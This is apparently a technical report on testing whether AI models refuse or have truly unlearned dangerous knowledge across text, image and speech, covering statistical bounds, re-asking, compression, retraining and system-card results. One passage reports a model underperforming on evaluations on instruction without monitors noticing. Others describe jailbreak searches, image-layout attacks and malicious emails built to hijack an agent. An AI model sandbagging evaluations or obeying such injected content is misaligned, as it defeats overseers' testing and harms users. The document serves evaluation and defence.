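|---|---|---|
| The model declines the typed requests in a test | New requests on the subject, a judge whose errors the testers have measured, and harmless requests to detect over-refusal | Other input forms, wordings and languages |
| It declines the same content in every input form it supports | Matched requests in each form, and a check that the model understood them | Attacks designed for this model |
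| A determined search over inputs fails | Attackers who adapt to the model's replies, in every form, with a stated budget | Better attackers, and changes to the weights |
| Compression or light retraining doesn't bring the capability back | Tests of compressed and retrained copies in every form, compared with a model that never had the knowledge | Longer retraining, and methods nobody has tried |

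Only the compression and retraining tests examine what the weights contain. A model could pass all the others by refusing.

A model can handle ordinary requests very well and still do very badly when someone searches for its weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biological requests in OpenAI's ordinary refusal test. It refused only 10.3% of the severe biological requests that an attacking model had written to get past refusal. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests.

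The attacks were designed to work on earlier OpenAI models, so the 10.3% probably overstates how often an ordinary attack would succeed. The 98.2% may make Astra look better than it is, because the attacks weren't adapted to it. But OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

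Failing to find an attack is stronger evidence when the search was more thorough. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for attacks on Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Its own testers found new ways to get help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block those methods. Four outside organisations found no attack that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The difference may be because the internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard rules, though the two groups may also have counted different things as successes. OpenAI doesn't mention images or audio in its account of these searches.

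OpenAI gives vetted organisations access to higher-risk biological outputs, so the knowledge has to stay in the model, and the company doesn't claim to have removed it. For a product like this, the relevant claims are about refusal and resistance to attack. Claims of removal matter more when a developer publishes a model's weights or promises a person that the model has forgotten them.

A capable model may also fail a test on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to detect this. The result is another reason not to treat a low score as proof of missing knowledge, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

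### One capability across several input forms

Suppose a developer has trained a model not to explain how to open the Corvane, an imaginary brand of safe, without its combination. The model accepts text, images and speech. Testers send 90 requests in each condition and count the replies that would help someone open the safe. All the numbers in the table are invented, and a dash means nobody ran the test.

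| Input form | Original wording | Reworded | Portuguese | Fifth turn of a conversation | Compressed copy | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| Picture of the text | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Photograph of the safe, typed question | 18 | 20 | 17 | – | – | – |
| Speech | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Request split between speech and typed text | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |

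The top left cell supports the claim that the model declines typed requests in the original wording, but the photograph row refutes the broader claim that it declines the same content in every form. The retrained copy gave 37 useful answers to typed requests, so the original model probably still held the knowledge, unless the retraining examples taught the copy the method again.

Testers filled in only 17 of the 30 cells. The dashes in the other 13 matter as much as the numbers, because they mark combinations that nobody tested. For example, nobody retrained the model and then showed it a photograph. A developer who reported only the cells with zeros could describe the model as safe in "text, images and speech" without stating anything false.

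Each column also changes only one condition, so the table doesn't cover combinations such as a reworded request in Portuguese, spoken to a compressed copy of the model on the fifth turn. Five input forms, two wordings, two languages, one or five turns, and three states of the weights make 120 combinations. At 90 requests each, a complete test would need 10,800 requests, plus harmless ones in every combination to check that the model still understands and answers them.

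Testers with a smaller budget could start with the combinations in which text-based changes have already failed. They could test a fact about a person with a photograph of that person, and a harmful request with images of the written request in several styles. Several styles are needed because Balaji and colleagues got near-zero scores on FigStep from models that failed on other layouts.

The columns for compressed and retrained copies matter most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone with the weights can also use them to compute an attack, as in the experiments with optimised noise in speech, so a full table for an open model also needs a column for such attacks.

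### What zero harmful answers can show

If a model gives no harmful answers in n trials, its true rate of harmful answers could still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

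If a model gives no harmful answers in 90 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3.3%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One harmful answer in 90 trials raises the bound to about 5.2%. To lower it to 0.1%, testers need 2,995 trials with no harmful answers.

Even a low rate of successful attacks may be too high if an attacker can keep trying, as the tests with hundreds of edited recordings showed. OpenAI accounts for this in its multi-turn tests, which a model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set limit.

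The calculation assumes that trials are independent, and attack attempts often aren't. In an OpenAI test, a model wrote malicious emails to hijack an AI agent powered by Astra. This is a different threat from a user's harmful request, but the same statistics apply. The attacker made 100 chains of attempts, revising each email using feedback on the previous one, and none of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.11% per attempt. But if the idea behind one email can't work, its revisions may fail too. Treating each chain as one trial gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the chance that a chain of about 26 attempts succeeds.

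A similar test delivered 16,600 malicious emails in 100 long sessions, and again none succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.02% per email or 3.0% per session. A report that gives only the number of attempts may lead readers to assume the lower figure.

A judge that misses harmful answers weakens the bound further. If it flags only 26% of them, as Llama Guard 4 did after unlearning, 90 trials with nothing flagged are compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to 12.6% (the unrounded 3.3% bound divided by 0.26).

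The bound also applies only to the kind of input that the testers sampled. Ninety typed requests in English give no bound for photographs, and testing 90,000 more would not change that. To extend the bound to photographs, the testers would have to assume that the model treats text and photographs alike, which is what they are supposed to be testing.

Pooling results across input forms can hide a failure in one of them. In the first column of the invented table, the model gave useful answers to 18 of 450 requests, or 4%, but all 18 came from the 90 photographs, a rate of 20%. If photographs made up 2% of ordinary use and the testers had sampled requests in that proportion, a test with 1,000 requests would include 20 photographs and produce about four useful answers, an overall rate of 0.4%. An attacker can choose to use only the weakest form, so the rate for that form is a better guide to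 the risk than the average.

If testers report a separate 95% bound for each of the 120 combinations, as many as six bounds could be too low on average, because each has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident in all 120 bounds at once and keep each at 3.3%, testers would need 234 trials per combination, or about 28,000 in total, with no harmful answers.

### Asking again

In most unlearning tests, models answer each question once, but Pan and Wang (2026) asked each question twice in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. They used several methods to make two text-only models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, unlearn hazardous biology, then tested them on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

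In one version of the test, the model was told when its answer was wrong and asked for the correct one. In another, it was asked to reconsider without any hint about whether it was right. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent, and the last row gives the score expected from random guessing.

| Model | First answer | After learning that it was wrong | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
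| Original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 41.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 26.8 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Guessing scores 50% in the middle column because the feedback rules out wrong answers. A guesser gets a quarter of the questions right at first and keeps those points. On the rest, it chooses among the three remaining options and is right a third of the time, which adds another 25 percentage points. Guessing could therefore explain part of the rise from 24.9% to 69.7% after NPO, but 69.7% is still well above 50%.

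The result of asking the model to reconsider is more persuasive, because the request contains no information about the answer. It nearly doubled the NPO model's score, which had looked like guessing. But on Zephyr, NPO alone stayed at about 25% after the same request, while a version that also trained on a retain set rose from 25.5% to 36.6%.

RMU held up better, but the model had also become less likely to change its answers. It revised only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told that they were wrong. When Pan and Wang prevented it from repeating its first answer, it chose correctly 36.8% of the time, only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Asking again therefore recovered little knowledge on these questions, but the result can't show whether RMU had removed the knowledge or blocked it more thoroughly.

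Stronger unlearning generally reduced recovery, but it also left the models almost never changing their answers. A model that repeats its first answer whatever the user writes will pass this test. Testers can check for this by asking for second answers on subjects the model was supposed to keep.

Earlier conversation can also bring answers back. Pan and Wang held a short question-and-answer session with the model, correcting its mistakes, before asking about the unlearned subject. Llama's accuracy rose even when the session covered an unrelated subject in a different question format. For Zephyr, the effect depended most on whether the earlier questions were also multiple choice. Corrections on questions from the hazardous set might have taught the model something relevant, but that can't explain the effect of unrelated questions.

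All of these tests used typed text. With images, a conversation can also convert one input form into another. A user could upload a photograph, ask who is in it, and then ask about that person by name. The user could also have a model transcribe a picture of a harmful request before asking it to respond. If unlearning from photographs stops a model from answering a question about a picture but leaves it able to name the person, a user might recover the fact in two turns, and testing each form in a single turn would miss this.

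### Compression

Many people who run an open model compress it first to fit it on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, such as 16 when each weight is stored in four bits. If unlearning moves a weight by less than the distance between two levels, the weight may round to the same level as it would have without unlearning.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested whether compression restores unlearned knowledge, using Llama-3.1-8B after it had unlearned hazardous biology from text. With unlearning methods based on gradient ascent, compression to four bits restored some of the lost accuracy, up to 5 percentage points according to the abstract and 6 to 7 according to the introduction. The paper also cites work from ICLR 2025 that reported recovery of up to 83%. Methods that stayed close to the original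 model didn't show this recovery, but at standard settings they had lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 1.6 points on average, so there was little to recover.

Sadhu and colleagues explain the problem with a limit on how far unlearning can move each weight without harming other knowledge:

$$|\Delta\theta_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\varepsilon_r}{|C|\,\bar{F}}}$$

Here ε_r is the permitted rise in the loss on the retain set, |C| is the number of weights that change, and F̄ measures how sensitive that loss is to an average weight. If all 8.03 billion weights change, the permitted rise is 0.02 and F̄ is about 1, the limit is about 0.0000022. The smallest gap between levels is about 0.00084, which is about 380 times larger.

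The researchers conclude that such small changes round to zero, which is true of most weights but not all. Suppose two adjacent levels are 0 and 0.001, with the boundary at 0.0005. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.0007 to 0.0006, both values round to 0.001 and the change disappears. If it lowers another weight from 0.00055 to 0.00045, the values round to 0.001 and 0, so compression makes the change ten times larger. With billions of weights, some will be close to a boundary. This may be why compression brought back only part of the lost accuracy in these experiments.

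Their own method, MANSU, changes only the layers that contribute most to answers about the unwanted subject, about 3.2% of the weights. After training, it enlarges any change in those layers that is too small to survive rounding. Compression then lowered accuracy on the forget set by a further 4 points instead of raising it, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within 3 points of the original. The researchers' formula predicts far more damage, because the enlarged changes are about 67 times larger than its limit for that number of weights. MANSU avoids changing the most sensitive weights, which could explain the discrepancy. The formula explains why small changes are fragile better than it predicts how much damage larger changes will do.

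A compression test takes little compute and needs no new training data, so there is little reason to skip it for an open model. Sadhu and colleagues tested only text. Compressing a vision-language model may also round the weights of its encoder and connector, which could make the model worse at reading images. A tester would then need to check whether poorer vision explained any drop in harmful answers to images.

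### Retraining and tests inside the model

Retraining is a harder test, and the unlearned models in Deeb and Roger's experiments failed it. Pan and Wang cite later work in which even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data brought unlearned knowledge back. Such data can't have taught the model the missing facts, so their return is a particularly clear sign that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. A customer who fine-tunes an open model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

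A developer who wants to claim removal also has to give the same retraining to a model that never saw the forget set. If the unlearned model learns the material in a tenth of the steps that the other model needs, it had probably retained some of it. The test gives no evidence of retention if both models learn at the same speed.

Sarwar and colleagues give a formal version of this standard. Let M_r be a model retrained without the forget set and M_u the unlearned model. For any set of outcomes R, both of these must hold:

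$$P[M_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M_u \in R] + \delta$$

$$P[M_u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M_r \in R] + \delta$$

The constants ε and δ set how much the models may differ, and if both are zero the models must match exactly. Suppose R is the outcome in which a model reveals a certain phone number, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. If the retrained model reveals the number 1% of the time by chance, the unlearned model may reveal it at most 1.2% of the time.

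The standard covers every possible outcome, including particular values of the weights, and its probabilities refer to repeated runs of training and unlearning. No set of questions can show that a large model meets it. A test can only find a violation, such as an answer that the unlearned model gives to a photograph but the retrained model doesn't.

Sadhu and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. They estimate how much each internal connection contributes to the unwanted answers, before and after unlearning, and measure the total change:

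$$\mathrm{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e \left|s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta')\right|}{\sum_e \left|s_e(\theta)\right|}$$

In this formula, s_e is the contribution of connection e, θ is the original model and θ′ is the unlearned one. For example, if two connections contribute 3 and 1 before unlearning and 0.5 each afterwards, the score is (2.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.75. A score near zero means the connections still work as before, even if the model now refuses. The researchers treat a score near 1 as a sign that unlearning has dismantled the connections.

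This test could detect a model that has learned only to refuse, but a high score is weaker evidence of removal. MANSU scored 1.143, but editing a randomly chosen part of the model of the same size, to the same depth of forgetting, still produced a score of 0.743. The researchers acknowledge that broad damage can also produce a high score, and recommend a second measurement to detect it.

The measurement also depends on the prompts used to find the connections. Typed prompts alone may miss connections that matter only for photographs. Fang and colleagues, for example, found separate neurons for some picture questions. For a vision-language model, testers would have to trace the connections separately for each type of input.

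The retraining experiments by Deeb and Roger also used only text, but their design would work with photographs. A tester could make a model unlearn facts about 100 people from written passages, retrain it on photographs of 50 of them paired with the correct facts, and then test it on the other 50 with both typed questions and photograph questions. If accuracy returned for the photograph questions but not the typed ones, the unlearning would have removed the facts more thoroughly for typed questions than for photographs.

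### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer can avoid unlearning by filtering out the unwanted material before training. In principle, this produces the model that unlearning is meant to approximate. Compression or light retraining could not return this model to an earlier state in which it had the knowledge, because no such state existed.

Liu's study of spoken questions shows, on a small scale, the advantage of leaving facts out of training. The model trained without the private facts revealed almost none of them and lost no accuracy on harmless questions. But that comparison used invented people and a single round of fine-tuning, so the private facts were easy to separate from the rest. This would be harder in trillions of tokens from the web, where the same fact may appear in thousands of places.

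Filtering also can't prevent a model from inferring the filtered information from its other knowledge, as Khan and colleagues' reference models did for many of the forget questions. This is hardly a concern for a phone number, but a model with good general knowledge of chemistry may be able to reconstruct missing steps in a chemical process.

For models that accept several input forms, the filter has to cover all of them, because photographs of web pages or recordings of lectures can keep a subject in the training data after the pages themselves are removed. A harmless picture and a harmless caption can also be harmful together. Sarwar and colleagues describe methods that give each image-text pair a weight between 0 and 1, so a suspicious pair counts for less or not at all. Those methods were built to weaken hidden triggers planted in the data, but a filter for dangerous knowledge could score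 pairs the same way.

Developers filter their data to some extent. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models released in July 2026, mentions classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content and processes that reduce personal information. It doesn't report how much material the filters removed, whether they check recordings as well as text, or what the models can't do as a result. Without such results, filtering is a reasonable precaution but doesn't show that a capability is absent.

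Timing also limits filtering, because a developer has to decide what to filter before an expensive training run, while requests to delete personal data arrive afterwards. Filtering therefore suits broad subjects that a developer can identify in advance. Individual cases are left to unlearning, and they are where it needs to be most precise.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Current system cards include tests with images and speech, but their results are hard to compare with text results. In one of the few dangerous-capability tests with images, models troubleshoot virology experiments. The test has 322 questions, some with a picture, and the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI uses 31% as its warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored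 50.6% and 49.1%.

These headline scores combine questions with and without pictures. They show that the models can use images in this kind of work, but not whether a picture changes how likely they are to refuse. OpenAI's descriptions of its other three tests of laboratory skills don't mention images. For some more advanced biological tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is a good way to measure a capability that refusal might hide. If OpenAI ran matched questions in each input form, the same version could show how much each form contributes to refusal.

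Tests of refusal with images cover fewer subjects than those without. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions it released in August, gives results in four categories for requests that combine text and images. For each category, the table shows the percentage of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies that didn't break OpenAI's rules, next to the percentage for the closest category in OpenAI's main safety test.

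| Category | Main safety test | Text-and-image test |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Extremism | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Self-harm | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| Sexual or erotic content | 91.4 | 98.6 |

The main test consists of difficult conversations on which earlier models had done badly, while the image test uses different requests, so comparing their results does not show that images make the model safer. The measure also counts any permitted reply as a success, even if the model misread the picture. The image results lack the main test's two categories for illicit behaviour, violent and nonviolent. This gap is significant because attackers use FigStep and similar methods to obtain instructions for illicit acts.

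The card doesn't give the number of image requests, but its extremism results suggest an upper limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0% with images, while the June version of the previous ChatGPT model scored 98.2%. The rate of unsafe replies was therefore almost three times as high (5.0% against 1.8%), yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference in the image tests. If OpenAI compared these two models using independent samples of equal size and the usual 5% significance threshold, the category had fewer than about 250 requests. A sample that small can reveal a large failure but isn't enough to support a claim that failures are rare.

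GPT-6 Astra went through the same kind of image test in September. OpenAI reports that it generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards, including updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and one for the voice model GPT-Live-1.1.

Anthropic tests its models on single requests and on conversations of several turns, and the results can differ. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but over several turns it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Safety instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation in its own app improved the results. Because an instruction can't remove knowledge, this improvement is suppression, and a customer who replaces the instructions might not get it.

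For speech, OpenAI built new tests as well as converting old ones. In one new test, it generated requests from its safety policies, converted them to audio and played them to GPT-Live-1. The model's rate of safe responses averaged 95% over eight categories and ranged from 84% to 100%. Mental health was the weakest category at 84%, though the previous voice model scored only 57% on it.

OpenAI based the other test on real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. GPT-Live-1 scored between 82% and 97%, with the lowest score on emotional reliance. According to the card, OpenAI transcribed the audio and then generated the model's reply, so it is unclear whether the model received the recording or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the results show how the model handles transcribed speech and miss anything that depends on sound.

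Neither test has a typed version, although OpenAI compared speech with text for GPT-4o in 2024. Readers therefore can't tell whether GPT-Live-1 is safer in speech or in text. People also tried to break the model's safety training by hand, including by changing the sound, but the card gives no success rates.

The card has no dangerous-capability scores from speech either. OpenAI judged that neither voice model could plausibly reach its "High" risk level when working alone. But both can pass difficult work to OpenAI's more capable models, whose safeguards OpenAI then relies on. The card doesn't state whether the second model receives the recording or a written version of the request. If it receives text, its text-based refusals should apply much as they do in a cascade, apart from errors or omissions in the written version. If it receives audio, those refusals would need to be tested separately.
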